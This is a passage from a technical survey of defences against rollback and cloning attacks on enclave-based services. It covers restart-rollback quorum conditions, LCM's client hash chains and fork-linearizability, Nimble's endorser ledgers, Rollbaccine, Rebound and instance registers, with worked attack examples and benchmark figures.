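The extra machines do not slow the system much. In tests on Braft, a program that keeps copies of a database in step, *Chimera* reports throughput about 10 per cent lower with 3f + 1 machines than with 2f + 1 when f is small, and about 20 per cent lower at f = 20 (61 machines against 41). Chimera's own design uses 2f + 1 machines. It uses a trusted counter only for the few facts that no other machine has, such as how a machine voted in the election of a leader, and recovers the long log of transactions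 from the other machines.

### Flagging machines that have restarted

An enclave can be rolled back only when it restarts, and it can detect a restart because its code always runs from the beginning. *RR* (Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues, 2023) uses this to reduce the number of machines that have to answer. In its restart-rollback model, a restarted machine marks all its replies as suspicious until it has confirmed with enough others that its state is fresh.

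The model has two fixed limits. At most M machines may be rolled back, and at most F may be unreachable at any moment. For N machines, a write quorum W and a read quorum R, the conditions are

W > M

N − F ≥ W

R > N − W + min(s, M)

where s is the number of suspicious replies that the reader receives. Because of the first condition, at least one machine still has the latest value after the worst permitted rollback. The second lets writes finish while F machines are unreachable. In the third, N − W machines may have missed the write and up to min(s, M) more may have lost it, so the reader needs at least one answer beyond those.

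Dinis and colleagues give an example with ten machines in four data centres. One provider runs two centres with two machines each, and two other providers each run one centre with three machines. Any one centre can fail, which takes down at most three machines, so F = 3. Any one provider may be dishonest, and none controls more than four machines, so M = 4. If a write needs seven machines, a read normally needs only four. The read needs six if two replies are suspicious, and eight if four or more are. When a centre with three machines is down, only seven machines can answer, so a reader that needs eight has to wait.

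The smallest group the conditions allow is N = M + F + 1, which is three machines when M = F = 1. This is compatible with the lower bound because the model does not guarantee progress in the bad case. In the attack on A, B and C, the reset machine B would mark its replies as suspicious, so C would need to hear from all three machines. C would then wait for A, which stalls the system but keeps it consistent.

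In tests by Dinis and colleagues, protocols built on this model performed like ordinary ones that tolerate only crashes, with 1.25 to 55 times the throughput of protocols that tolerate arbitrary misbehaviour. The model's weakness is the choice of M. If one cloud company runs all the machines and may be dishonest, M equals N, and no group size satisfies the conditions.

### The smallest possible group

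Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, worked out exactly how many machines it takes to store a single shared value that many clients can read and overwrite. They count three things: the number k of machines that may fail in any way, the number r of those that may be rolled back, and the number b of honest machines that may crash but eventually stay up with their state intact. The value can survive if and only if

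n ≥ 2k + min(b, r) + 1

The minimum reflects two ways of treating a machine that has restarted. If readers ignore it, writes reach n − k machines and reads rely on n − k − b. The two sets must share at least one machine, so n ≥ 2k + b + 1. If readers accept its answers, both sets have n − k machines and must share at least r + 1, so that the shared machines outnumber the rollbacks. This requires n ≥ 2k + r + 1. The designer can pick whichever option needs fewer machines.

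With k = r = 2, five machines are enough if no honest machine ever crashes, six if one does, and seven if two or more do. Protocols that tolerate two machines misbehaving arbitrarily also need seven, so the enclaves don't save any machines if honest restarts are common. Reads are still faster with enclaves, taking four message delays instead of the eight in those protocols.

TEE-Rex, an algorithm by Keshavarzi and colleagues, also sets no fixed limit on how many machines may roll back, as long as rollbacks do not happen too often. It needs neither a disk nor a trusted counter. The group needs n ≥ d + c + 1 machines, where d is the number that may fail for good or keep crashing forever, and c is the number that may crash at least once, including those d. Five machines can therefore cope with three that crash at some point, one of them permanently.

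Recovery is hard because a restarted machine cannot safely rejoin just by copying the newest state it finds in a quorum. As with B and C in the four-machine example, a write in progress may depend on state the machine lost when it restarted. Keshavarzi and colleagues found safety bugs in some earlier designs with recovery. TEE-Rex never returns a stale value, however often the machines crash, but it is only guaranteed to make progress if crashes are infrequent or enough machines never crash. A host that keeps restarting machines can therefore stop the service but cannot roll back its state.

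## LCM: letting the clients remember

ROTE keeps its counters on a group of servers that somebody has to set up and run. Most services already have clients whose computers the host doesn't control. Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), which Brandenburger and colleagues published in 2017, uses these clients to hold the evidence of the service's history. Each client stores the number of its last request and a hash of everything the service had done up to then. It sends both values with its next request, and the enclave compares them with its own record.

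The idea comes from file storage on servers without enclaves. *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) begins with a simple design in which every client downloads the complete signed history of the files, checks it, adds its own operation and signs the result. In LCM, clients can rely on the program in the enclave to compute correct answers, so they only have to store and compare a few values.

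An administrator sets up the service once, first attesting the enclave and then giving it one key for encrypting its saved state and another for encrypting messages. All clients also get the message key. The clients have to trust one another and follow the protocol, but they don't need to be in contact.

### One request

The enclave keeps the number t of the latest operation and a hash h of the history. It also has a table with a row for each client, which contains the number of that client's last operation, the hash after that operation, and the last number that the client has acknowledged. When client i wants to perform an operation o:

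1. The client sends i, o and its two stored values, the number t_c and the hash h_c.
2. The enclave checks that t_c and h_c match the client's row, and halts if they don't.
3. It raises t by one, performs the operation, and computes a new hash:

   h(new) = Hash(h(old) ‖ o ‖ t ‖ i)

4. It writes the new t and h in the client's row. It also records t_c as acknowledged, because the client could only have learned that number from the previous reply.
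5. It encrypts the service's state together with the table and passes the file to the host's disk.
6. It replies with t, h, the result of the operation, the client's old hash h_c, and a number q, which shows how far a majority of clients has acknowledged the history.
7. The client checks that the returned h_c equals its own, which ties the reply to its latest request. It then stores the new t and h.

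Step 2 also stops the host from replaying an old request to the same instance, because the row has since changed. The extra values add 45 bytes to a request and 46 to a reply. Memoir used a similar chain of hashes but kept the newest hash in protected memory on the host's machine.

### Two clients and two instances

Suppose clients A and B share an account. A has deposited 100 coins in operation 1, and B has checked the balance in operation 2, so A holds 1 and h1, and B holds 2 and h2. The host now starts a second instance from the latest file. It connects A to the first instance, E1, and B to the second, E2, and each client pays out 60 coins.

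| | A, connected to E1 | B, connected to E2 |
|---|---|---|
| Client sends | pay 60, with 1 and h1 | pay 60, with 2 and h2 |
| Client's row in the table | 1 and h1, a match | 2 and h2, a match |
| New hash | x = Hash(h2 ‖ pay 60 ‖ 3 ‖ A) | y = Hash(h2 ‖ pay 60 ‖ 3 ‖ B) |
| Client receives | paid, with 3 and x | paid, with 3 and y |
| History in this instance | deposit, query, payment by A | deposit, query, payment by B |
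| Balance | 40 | 40 |

Both checks succeed because the file contained a correct row for each client. An honest enclave could have produced either history, and A cannot know that B has done anything since operation 2. Across the two histories, 120 coins have been paid out of an account that held 100.

The host can maintain the fork only while it keeps sending A's requests to E1 and B's to E2. If it sends A's next request to E2, the request contains 3 and x, but E2's row for A still contains 1 and h1, so E2 halts. B's next request would halt E1 in the same way. The clients could also detect the fork by comparing their records over the telephone, because each has an operation numbered 3 with a different hash, and a single enclave uses each number only once.

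The clients may not learn that an instance has halted, because the host carries all messages. In the published pseudocode, the enclave halts before it saves anything. A host that has misdirected A's request could therefore restart E2 from its newest file and forward the same request to E1, where it matches. A would notice only a delay. LCM stops A from receiving an answer based on B's separate history, but it doesn't ensure that anyone detects the attempt.

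Which client returns first also matters. Suppose the host runs only one instance and, after A's payment, restarts it from the file saved after operation 2. A's next request exposes the rollback, but if B's request arrives first, it matches the restored state and B sees a balance of 100.

### Fork-linearizability

With an honest host, LCM is linearizable, which means that operations take effect one at a time, in an order that respects real time, so a read returns the latest completed write. Cachin, shelat and Shraer, in *Efficient Fork-Linearizable Access to Untrusted Shared Memory* (2007), explain why no protocol can guarantee this on a dishonest server if the clients aren't in contact. After client A's operation, the server can restore its earlier memory and send client B exactly the messages B would have received if A had never called. An enclave doesn't prevent this unless it has storage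 that the host cannot roll back.

Clients can still get fork-linearizability. It requires that each client's observations fit a history with these properties:

1. The history contains all the client's own completed operations.
2. Its order respects real time.
3. Every result is what the program would return if it performed the operations one at a time in that order.
4. If an operation appears in the histories of two clients, everything before it is the same in both.

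The two histories in the example meet all four conditions. But if the host later showed A's payment to B, B's history would have to contain both payments, and an honest program would have refused whichever came second. So once the host has separated two clients, it has to keep them separated permanently.

Brandenburger and colleagues call this the strongest consistency that clients can have without contacting each other or using trusted non-volatile memory. Cachin and colleagues prove that a dishonest server can also violate sequential consistency, which requires a single shared history but preserves only the order of each client's own operations, not their order in real time. Suppose entries X and Y are empty. Client A writes X and then reads Y, while client B writes Y and then reads X. The server hides each client's write from the other, so both reads find nothing. No single order of the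 four operations can produce this result, because the last operation must be a read, and by then the entry it reads has a value.

Cachin and colleagues also prove that fork-linearizability sometimes requires a client to wait for another client to take a step, even on an honest server. LCM never makes clients wait this way, and its published pseudocode falls slightly short of the full definition. The host can copy A's encrypted request and give it to both instances at different times. E1 performs A's payment and A receives the reply. B queries E2 and still sees 100 coins. The host then gives the copy to E2, which accepts it because its row for A still matches, and B's next query shows 40. B has now seen an operation from the other side of the split, later than it happened. Only one operation per client can cross this way, because A's next request contains a hash that E2 doesn't have. Brandenburger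 and colleagues mention the waiting problem and weaker definitions that avoid it, yet they state that LCM ensures fork-linearizability for every operation.

### Stable operations

The number q in each reply identifies the latest operation that is stable among a majority, meaning that more than half of the clients have it in their histories. A client uses q to judge which of its operations are safe from a fork. If five clients have acknowledged operations up to 12, 9, 8, 5 and 3 respectively, three of them have reached operation 8, so q is 8.

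Only one side of a split can contain more than half of the clients. The operations that become stable therefore form a single linearizable history, even during an attack. With two clients, a majority means both, so q stops rising on both sides once the host separates A and B. If A and B treat a payment as final only when it is stable, neither payment of 60 coins becomes final. If a third client, C, is on A's side and keeps sending requests, only A's payment becomes stable.

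This protection takes time. Suppose every client sends a request every ten seconds. After A's payment, another client may take ten seconds to receive a later number and ten more to acknowledge it. A learns of the acknowledgement only with its own next request, so it may wait about half a minute. Clients with nothing to do can send dummy operations to keep q rising. If q stops rising, that doesn't prove an attack, because the other clients may be offline.

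Li and colleagues suggest a way to limit how long a split can go unseen. A trusted machine, called a time stamp box, updates one file every five seconds. Users who see its updates know that the server can have separated them only within the last five seconds. A trusted client could do the same job in LCM, but the service would then depend on somebody keeping that client online.

### Crashes and moves between machines

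LCM has no counter that could stop matching the saved file, so an ordinary crash need not destroy the state. A client that receives no reply repeats its request and marks it as a retry. If the enclave crashed before saving the operation, the client's values still match, and the enclave performs the operation. If it crashed afterwards, the saved row is one step ahead of the client, but because the request is marked as a retry, the enclave doesn't treat the mismatch as a rollback and sends the saved result again.

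Clients must also look after their own records. A client that restores an old backup of its computer would send outdated values, and the enclave would halt as if the host had attacked it.

LCM needs no hardware beyond the enclave, and the service can move to another machine. The enclave encrypts the saved state with the administrator's key and seals only that key to the processor. To move, the old enclave attests a new one on the other machine, sends it the key over a protected channel and stops processing requests. The new enclave decrypts the state from shared storage and continues. The clients don't notice the move, and the administrator has to step in only if the old machine has failed permanently. With a hardware counter, somebody would have to read the last value on the old machine and set it on the new one.

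However, the old enclave stays stopped only until its next restart. The host can restart it from a file saved before the move, and the enclave can still unseal the key. The two machines are then in the same position as E1 and E2, and LCM exposes the split only if the host sends a client of one machine to the other. Memoir's protected memory, by contrast, prevented the host from bringing back a retired version.

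### Throughput

Brandenburger and colleagues tested LCM on a key-value store, a database that keeps each value under a name. They ran it on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-6700 processor and simulated up to 32 clients with YCSB, a standard benchmark for such databases. The workload was half reads and half writes, on 1,000 objects of 100 bytes each.

| Version, without waiting for the disk | Throughput |
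|---|---|
| SGX store | 0.42 to 0.78 times the store without SGX |
| SGX store with LCM, one request at a time | 0.67 to 0.95 times the SGX store |
| SGX store with LCM, batches of up to 16 | 0.72 to 0.98 times the SGX store |
| SGX store with a simulated counter | about 12 operations a second |

LCM's relative overhead falls as objects get larger, because the number of extra bytes stays the same. With eight clients, LCM lowered throughput by 20 per cent for 100-byte objects and by 11 per cent for 2,500-byte objects.

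LCM with batching was 96 to 2,063 times as fast as the version with a counter. Brandenburger and colleagues simulated that counter by pausing for 60 milliseconds at each increment, the delay they had measured for Intel's counters on Windows. The comparison favors LCM, because the counter version's constant rate suggests that it made one increment per request, and batching would have sped up that version too.

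The best figures also come from tests in which the server replied before the data was safely on disk. A power cut could then erase a state that clients had already seen, and LCM would treat the loss as a rollback. When the server waited for the disk, LCM reached 0.69 times the throughput of the SGX store without batching, and 0.71 to 0.75 times with batching in both. These figures apply to a service that must survive crashes, and they are still far better than those for incrementing a counter on every request.

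### Detecting forks and counting copies

In *Rollbaccine*, Chu and colleagues distinguish rollback detection from rollback resistance. A system with detection may lose its data in an attack but never continues from stale data, so the attack becomes a denial of service. A system with resistance also recovers the lost state. They classify LCM as detection only, but it falls somewhat short of their definition of detection, because E2 paid out 60 coins from stale data before any check could fail.

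Researchers are still working on ways to detect attacks after the fact. *HarborMaster* (2026), by Mishra, Thomas and colleagues, moves the checking to a specialized auditing service, which looks for rollbacks in a cluster of enclaves by checking for violations of cause and effect. The logging adds an overhead of 8 to 35 per cent on AMD's SEV-SNP.

LCM's clients take the place of such an outside service, and Briongos and colleagues describe them as a distributed trusted third party. This arrangement suits a small company whose employees share a database, but not the PIN service, where users are strangers and the host can pose as a user and guess PINs. All clients share one message key, so a single dishonest client could give it to the host, which could then read and forge everyone's messages.

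The clients also have to keep sending requests. Suppose a manager revokes a colleague's access to a file and then goes on holiday. If no other client has sent a request since, the host can restore the state from before the revocation, and the rollback goes undetected until the manager's next request.

A more basic problem with using LCM to cap copies is that it checks histories, not instances. A host could start a hundred instances from the same file, forward every request to all of them and return one reply. Each instance would compute the same numbers and hashes, so every check would succeed. *What are TEE-based Blokchains?* notes the same gap in blockchains that rely on a fixed set of trusted clients. Comparing the clients' views helps detect rollbacks there, but an operator can still use clones to get a more favorable random result, as with Ten.

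LCM's hash covers the requests but not the results. Two instances that have received the same requests therefore have the same hash, even if their random draws have led to different states. A host could give a client the result from one instance and send the next request to the other without failing a check.

If the host gives clients different histories, it can maintain at most one history per client, because each client's next request matches only the history that client has seen. Ten clients could be split among ten diverging instances. This limit does not apply to instances that run without answering any client.

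## Nimble: an append-only ledger as proof of the latest state

With LCM, a rollback can go unnoticed until the right client returns. Nimble, which Angel and colleagues presented in 2023, lets an enclave check its state as soon as it restarts, without help from its clients. A cloud company runs Nimble as a service, and customers don't have to trust the company for the check to work.

Each application has a ledger, a list where entries can be added but never changed or removed. The newest entry, called the tail, holds the application's latest state. To roll the application back, the host would have to pass off an earlier entry as the tail.

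### Endorsers, coordinators and storage

Nimble consists of three kinds of component:

- Ordinary cloud storage, such as Microsoft's Azure Tables, holds the complete ledgers.
- Endorsers are small programs that run in enclaves. Each one keeps the tail of every ledger in its protected memory, together with the number of entries.
- Coordinators are ordinary programs that pass requests to the storage and the endorsers.

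Customers have to trust only the code in enclaves. Every tail t contains the newest block of data b and a hash of the previous tail:

t(n) = (Hash(t(n−1)), b(n))

The tail therefore fixes the whole history of the ledger, as the hash chains in Memoir and LCM do.

An endorser generates a new key pair when it starts and proves by attestation that the public key belongs to a genuine endorser. It saves neither the private key nor the tails, so the host has no old state to restore, and an endorser that crashes can never come back. Its replacement is a new endorser with a new key. The endorser's code also has no function for removing an entry or lowering the count.

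An application accepts an answer only if it comes with a receipt, which consists of matching signatures from a majority of the endorsers, such as two out of three. Any two majorities share at least one endorser, so at least one signer of every receipt has processed the latest completed write.

### Writing and reading a state

The application knows the label ℓ of its ledger and the number c of entries. It also has a signing key sk that nobody else knows. To change its state from S to S′:

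1. The application signs the label, the new state and the next position: σ = Sign(sk, (ℓ, S′, c + 1)).
2. It asks Nimble to append the block B = (S′, σ) to ledger ℓ at position c + 1, which is called the expected index.
3. A coordinator adds the block to the ledger in cloud storage, then sends the request to the endorsers.
4. Each endorser checks that the expected index is exactly one more than its own count. If so, it updates the tail and the count and signs them. Otherwise it returns the error "OutOfOrder" with its current count.
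5. The coordinator collects a majority of signatures and returns them as the receipt.
6. The application checks the receipt and raises c by one. It can then safely release its reply to the user.

After a restart, the application reads its state back:

1. It sends the label and a new random number, the nonce.
2. Each endorser signs the ledger's tail, its count and the nonce.
3. The coordinator returns the newest block, its position i and a receipt.
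4. The application checks that the receipt covers its nonce, that its own signature on the block is valid, and that the signed position equals i. If any check fails, it stops and reports a rollback.

The nonce prevents the host from reusing an old receipt, the application's signature prevents it from inventing a state, and the signed position prevents it from adding an old state again. Suppose block 5 of the PIN service records no wrong guesses, and the host appends a copy of it as entry 9. The endorsers accept the copy because they don't check applications' signatures. But the PIN service then finds position 5 in the signature and position 9 in the receipt, and stops, so the host has damaged the ledger but gained no guesses.

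An application can keep a large state in another storage service and put only its hash in the ledger. It saves the state first, then appends the hash. With a plain counter, this order allowed the host to prepare two files with the same number and choose between them. The ledger entry contains the hash of only one file, so the other fails the check. If the application crashes between the two steps, it finds a saved state one position ahead of the ledger when it restarts and can finish the append. It can safely send the same append twice because only one request can succeed at each expected index.

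The ledger also helps when a host withholds an application's saved file and pretends that the application is starting for the first time. If the application tries to create its ledger again, the endorsers refuse because the label is already in use. This works only if the application contacts the same Nimble service as before. Each service's permanent identity is a hash of its first endorsers' public keys, and Angel and colleagues assume that this identity is public knowledge. If the host could choose which identity the application accepts, it could start a second service with empty ledgers and connect a clone to it.

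### Two clones append at the same position

Suppose clones A and B have both loaded entry 7, which records a balance of 100 coins. Each receives a request to pay out 60.

1. Both clones compute a new balance of 40, and both ask to append it at position 8.
2. A's request arrives first. The endorsers have 7 entries, so they accept it, and A gets a receipt and makes the payment.
3. B's request arrives. The endorsers now have 8 entries and would accept only position 9, so they refuse.
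4. B has no receipt and makes no payment. It rereads the ledger with a new nonce and finds A's entry. The signature is valid, because both clones have the same signing key.
5. B loads the balance of 40 and refuses to pay out 60.

The account has paid out 60 coins, and the ledger is still usable, as it would be with the conditional increment described earlier.

A dishonest coordinator could send A's block to endorser e1 and B's block to endorser e2. Each clone then has one signature and needs another from e3, but e3 accepts only one block at position 8, so at most one clone can get a receipt. Endorsers e1 and e2 hold different tails and can no longer return matching responses about this ledger. The attack makes the provider's own service less reliable but does not fork the account.

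Nimble does not block B for being a clone. Angel and colleagues describe the expected index as a form of concurrency control for applications in which several threads write to one ledger. Once B rereads the ledger, it is up to date and can make the next payment, and a hundred clones could take turns this way. A clone can still give outdated answers to balance queries unless the program reads the ledger before every answer. Even that does not limit how many clones can give the correct answer.

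B also computed its new balance before the endorsers refused the append. This is harmless for a payment, but a computation can cause harm even when its result never leaves the enclave. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. An earlier system, ElephantDP, computed a result before updating its record of the latest state. An attacker could start a computation, measure how long it took, kill the enclave before the update and repeat this without limit. The running times could reveal whether a person's data was in the dataset.

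Kirschte and colleagues reverse the order by adapting Memoir, which records each input before processing it. An application could use Nimble the same way, and B would then lose the race before processing its payment. But Memoir's crash recovery lets an enclave rerun the latest recorded input, so any number of clones could perform that same computation.

### Safety in the enclaves, availability outside

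Nimble has to provide safety, meaning that no application accepts an old state as the latest, and availability, meaning that requests eventually get an answer. Angel and colleagues put only the code for safety in enclaves. Trusted code couldn't guarantee availability, because a dishonest provider can always switch the service off. Ordinary software is enough for an honest provider, which wants its service to work.

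The network may lose an endorser's signature, so an untrusted program next to the endorser keeps a copy that the coordinator can fetch later. If an endorser has missed an entry, its "OutOfOrder" error includes its entry count, and the coordinator sends it the missing blocks from storage. Reads can also fail while an application is writing quickly, because the endorsers may briefly have different tails, with no majority agreeing on one. The coordinator then attaches the waiting read to the next append, and each endorser performs both in one step. A fault in any of this code can delay requests, but it can't produce a false receipt.

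The division keeps the trusted code short enough for customers to inspect:

| System | Lines of trusted code | Can replace its machines |
|---|---:|---|
| ROTE | 1,100 | no |
| Nimble | 2,300 | yes |
| Narrator | 5,100 | no |
| TEEMS, the storage service built on the restart-rollback model | 11,000 | no |
| CCF, Microsoft's framework for replicated services | 55,500 | yes |

Angel and colleagues warn that these systems use different programming languages and libraries, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Their safety argument depends on the enclaves' isolation, an assumption that *TeeDAO* (2026) identifies in most systems of this kind.

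If a majority of endorsers lose their memory at once, nobody can produce a receipt any more. The ledgers may be intact in storage, but no application can verify that they are complete. Angel and colleagues suggest that customers regularly save the tails of their ledgers somewhere they trust. After such a failure, a customer can compare its copy with the provider's and ask for a new Nimble service that starts from an agreed state. That state may be out of date, but the provider can't impose it without the customer's consent.

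### Replacing the endorsers

Crashed endorsers never return, so the provider has to replace them before it loses a majority. The replacement procedure must prevent the provider from starting new endorsers with old tails, which would roll back the ledgers.

Suppose the provider wants to replace endorsers e1, e2 and e3 with e4, e5 and e6.

1. **Finalize.** The coordinator sends the old endorsers the public keys of the new ones. Each old endorser signs a statement containing Nimble's identity, its final tails and the lists of old and new keys. It then erases its signing key. Two of the three must do this.
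2. **Initialize.** The coordinator gives the new endorsers Nimble's identity, the two lists and a set of tails. They store this information but do not yet process requests.
3. **Activate.** The coordinator gives each new endorser the signed statements from both groups. The new endorser starts work only if a majority of the old group has finalized in favour of exactly this new group, and a majority of the new group has the same tails. It also checks that those tails continue the old ones.

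For the last check, suppose e1 stopped after 7 entries and e2 after 8. The coordinator supplies entry 8, and the new endorser adds it to e1's tail and checks that the result equals e2's tail. Entries can only be added, so the new group can't start with fewer than 8. Every write with a receipt reached two old endorsers, and at least one of them was among the two that finalized, so no completed write is lost.

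The new endorsers take over Nimble's identity, along with the tail and count of every ledger. They don't receive the old signing keys, and the complete ledgers stay in cloud storage. Every signature covers the identity and the list of current endorsers, so an application that has been offline during several replacements can fetch the current list, check the endorsers' attestations and verify new receipts.

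The old and new groups can't both accept writes, because once two old endorsers have erased their keys, the third can't form a majority. The provider can't create two rival successors either. An old endorser finalizes only once and returns the same statement if the coordinator repeats the request. Each successor would need statements from two of the three old endorsers, so at least one endorser would have had to name both successors. This holds only if the two statements for each successor come from different endorsers. The published pseudocode counts statements but shows no check for duplicates, so an implementation has to ensure that they do.

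Angel and colleagues also consider a provider that breaks the rules by putting e1 in both groups. The provider finalizes e2 and e3, then activates e4 and e5 as members of the group e1, e4 and e5. Endorser e1 still signs for the old list, so its signatures don't count in the new group, and it is the only endorser still signing for the old one. The only effect is that the new group lacks the spare machine that would have let it survive a crash.

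Nimble stops processing requests while it replaces endorsers. In tests, replacing three endorsers with three others took 0.8 seconds with 100,000 ledgers and 7.1 seconds with a million. The million-ledger test transferred 1.68 gigabytes. A provider could shorten these pauses by dividing the ledgers among separate groups of endorsers.

Changing the endorsers' code is harder, because a new endorser normally requires the old ones to have the same measurement. Angel and colleagues sketch a procedure in which customers inspect the new code and decide whether to accept it. But they know of no way to prove that the provider replaced a faulty version before somebody exploited it.

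### The proof in Dafny

Angel and colleagues proved that Nimble's core protocol is safe using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They showed that whenever Nimble produces valid receipts, the ledger is linearizable, so a read returns the latest completed write. Their proof follows a method called IronFleet, which assumes machines fail only by crashing, and extends it to coordinators and storage that can return anything.

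The core protocol has a fixed group of endorsers. Angel and colleagues cover the replacement of endorsers with shorter arguments in prose, like the one above about majorities. The proof also assumes that enclaves and signatures work as intended. The tested endorsers were written in Rust and C++, not Dafny.

Wang, Niu and colleagues point out in *Formally Verifying a Rollback-Prevention Protocol for TEEs* (2024) that the Nimble paper explains little of how the proof was done. They give a detailed proof of another protocol, TIKS, which resembles ROTE. They had to simplify how a restarted machine recovers its data so that their proof tool could handle TIKS.

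Linearizability is a better property to prove here than the one researchers proved for BI-SGX, where two clones could still store different data under the same index. Two clones that use Nimble are two clients of one ledger, and linearizability rules out different entries at the same position. It does not cover what an application does without consulting the ledger.

### Speed

Angel and colleagues ran three endorsers in different zones of Microsoft's Azure cloud, so that the failure of one data centre would leave a majority. These are the results with endorsers on AMD's SEV-SNP:

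| Storage | Operation | Requests per second | Median delay |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| In memory | Read or append | about 50,000 | under 2.5 ms |
| Azure Tables | Read | about 50,000 | under 3 ms |
| Azure Tables | Append | about 2,600 to 3,000 | 30 to 40 ms |

With storage in memory, 90% of requests took less than 3.2 milliseconds. This is a best case, because that store had no second copy and would lose the ledgers in a crash. The Azure Tables version kept copies in several regions, but some of its appends took up to two seconds, and Azure's cap on table operations per account limited throughput. Reads don't use the storage, because the endorsers keep a copy of the newest block. The tests did not batch requests. SGX endorsers were slower than those on AMD processors, partly because they had to switch repeatedly between the enclave and the host's network software.

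An append on Azure Tables is still faster than an increment of Intel's old counters, and nothing wears out. Either version of Nimble would be more than fast enough for the PIN service with a million users, which needs one update every 2.6 seconds.

Angel and colleagues modified the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which stores files for large data-processing jobs, to find out how much work it takes to adapt an existing program. This took three person-months and 1,689 lines of code. Their version appends to Nimble once every 100 operations, so at full speed a host could roll back the last few tens of milliseconds of work undetected. Some file operations ran two to three times slower, but most complete data-processing jobs took about as long as before.

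### No sign of Nimble in a product

Nimble does not appear to be part of any product. Microsoft explains on Nimble's source code page how to reproduce the paper's results and add endorsers, but mentions no commercial service there. In 2023 the software still needed an outside monitoring program to decide when to replace endorsers.

Companies that need rollback protection have built their own. Chu and colleagues list systems in production from Signal, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and Nimble is not among them. Signal's PIN service, the main example in the Nimble paper, now runs a modified version of Raft, a standard protocol for keeping several machines in agreement. Microsoft sells a ledger service called Azure Confidential Ledger, but according to *Chimera* it runs on CCF. This evidence doesn't rule out that Nimble is in use, since a cloud company could run it internally without announcing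 it.

### Rollbaccine: protecting the whole disk

As the three months of work on HDFS show, programmers who use Nimble have to find every piece of state that needs protection and change the code that saves it. Rollbaccine, a disk-level system by Chu and colleagues, needs no such changes. It encrypts every write and sends a copy to at least one backup machine, which also runs in an enclave. Its main machine keeps hashes of the disk's contents in protected memory and checks every read against them.

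Waiting for the backup at every write would be slow, so Rollbaccine waits only at writes that must survive a crash, such as when a database confirms a transaction. Programs already mark these writes for the disk. Rollbaccine copies the others in the background. After a restart, the machine gets the hashes from a backup, checks its whole disk against them and replaces anything out of date. In one test, checking a 600-gigabyte disk took about six and a half minutes.

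| Test | Cost compared with an unprotected disk |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL database | Throughput down 15%, delay up 19% |
| HDFS | Throughput down by at most 5% |
| Simulated web server | Little difference |
| Simulated mail server | Throughput down 71%, delay 2.7 times as long |

The mail server does badly because it asks for a guaranteed write every four operations.

Chu and colleagues also report that Rollbaccine was 208 times as fast as the Nimble version of HDFS on operations that write data. For that comparison, Nimble ran with one append per operation, which removes the gap of 100 unprotected operations but reduces Nimble's throughput to fewer than 100 operations a second. In the abstract of the journal version, they instead describe Rollbaccine as on a par with systems that require changes to the application. The 208-fold difference is therefore best read as the slowdown from using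 Nimble for every small write to a file system.

A host could also create a clone by pretending that a machine has crashed, waiting for the customer to start a replacement, and then splitting traffic between the two. To prevent this, Rollbaccine requires the customer or a trusted service to give each restarted machine a new identity. The replacement registers a new group of machines with CCF and cancels the earlier groups, after which the backups ignore the old machine.

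Rollbaccine handles reads on the main machine without contacting a backup, so an old machine can keep computing and answering queries from its disk. It stops only when it needs a backup to confirm a write.

### Rebound: going back on purpose

The owner of a system sometimes needs to restore an earlier state, for instance because a new software version crashes. Nimble has no operation for this and treats every old state as an attack. An administrator could append the old contents as a new entry, but Nimble would not record that this was a rollback or check whether the old version was still permitted.

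*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes Rebound, which adds authorized rollbacks. If version 12 of a program is faulty and the administrator wants version 9 back, a trusted program called the reference monitor creates version 13 with the contents of version 9. It also records where the contents came from and, if required, who asked for them. Neither the history nor the underlying hardware counter or counter service ever goes back.

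The administrator needs a reliable list of the versions to choose from. If the list were just another file on the host's disk, the host could supply an old one, along with the valid seal from that time. Version 5 might appear on it as a safe choice even though the company has since withdrawn it over a security hole. Rebound prevents this by combining the hashes of three records, which are the versions, the saved restore points and the log of all actions:

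R = Hash(versions ‖ restore points ‖ log)

The monitor seals the list R together with the current counter value, so an old list no longer matches the counter. To withdraw a version, the monitor adds a permanent mark called a tombstone and refuses any later request to restore that version.

After a crash, Rebound raises the counter by two. A host may have timed the crash to leave behind an unfinished state prepared for the next counter value, and skipping that value invalidates any such state.

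In tests with software releases, Rebound added less than a second to small builds and about 10 seconds to one that normally took 220 seconds. With an empty history, recording a change took up to 400 milliseconds per object, compared with about 40 for Nimble. After 100 releases, recording a change with Rebound took between half a second and a second. Burke and colleagues attribute much of this delay to the software library they used. Rebound is fast enough for a company that releases software a few times a day, but not for a database that has to protect each transaction.

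Rebound's security argument is less rigorous than Nimble's. Burke and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the first version, from November 2025, that they formally prove Rebound's security properties. In the revised paper, they describe their analysis of these properties as informal.

Rebound also can't check whether an authorized rollback is a good idea. If an administrator restored an earlier state of the PIN service, the count of wrong guesses would return to its earlier value, as in an attack. The log would record who did it, but the extra guesses would already be available. Burke and colleagues leave the rules about which rollbacks to allow to the system's owner, and suggest requiring approval from two of three administrators for the most damaging commands.

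A tombstone partly meets the fourth condition for a cap, that a retired instance stays retired. It stops the monitor from restoring a withdrawn version, but does not affect an instance of that version that is already running and never contacts the monitor.

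## Admitting and retiring instances: registers, leases and votes

Nimble prevents two copies of a program from writing conflicting entries, but both copies can keep running. To control which copies run, a register outside the enclaves has to admit each instance, refuse new ones when all the places are taken, and determine when a place is free again. The last task is the hardest because a host can make a running instance look dead.

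### A new key for every instance

Most of these systems admit an instance in roughly the same way:

1. When it starts, the instance generates a new key pair or a random number and keeps the secret part only in its working memory.
2. It attests itself to the register and includes the new public key or number.
3. The register checks the measurement and counts the places already taken. If fewer than N are taken, it records the newcomer. Otherwise it refuses.
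4. Only then does the instance receive the program's secrets, such as the key to a database, encrypted so that no other instance can read them.

A clone generates a different key, so it needs its own place in the register. The register has to count the existing instances and record the new one in a single step, or two instances could both take the last place.

Twilight, one of the 29 combinations of enclaves and blockchains that Wilde and colleagues examined, uses such keys to protect payments. Its machines send each other payments encrypted with the receiving enclave's public key, and a contract on the blockchain ties each payment channel to two particular keys. A dishonest operator can start a second enclave and give it a copy of an encrypted payment, but that enclave has a different private key and can't decrypt the payment.

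A Twilight enclave never saves its key, so it has a new identity when it restarts after a crash. Systems that keep a list of members then have to update the list. Saving the key to disk would avoid these updates, but clones could then share the key, just as they could share a sealed permit.

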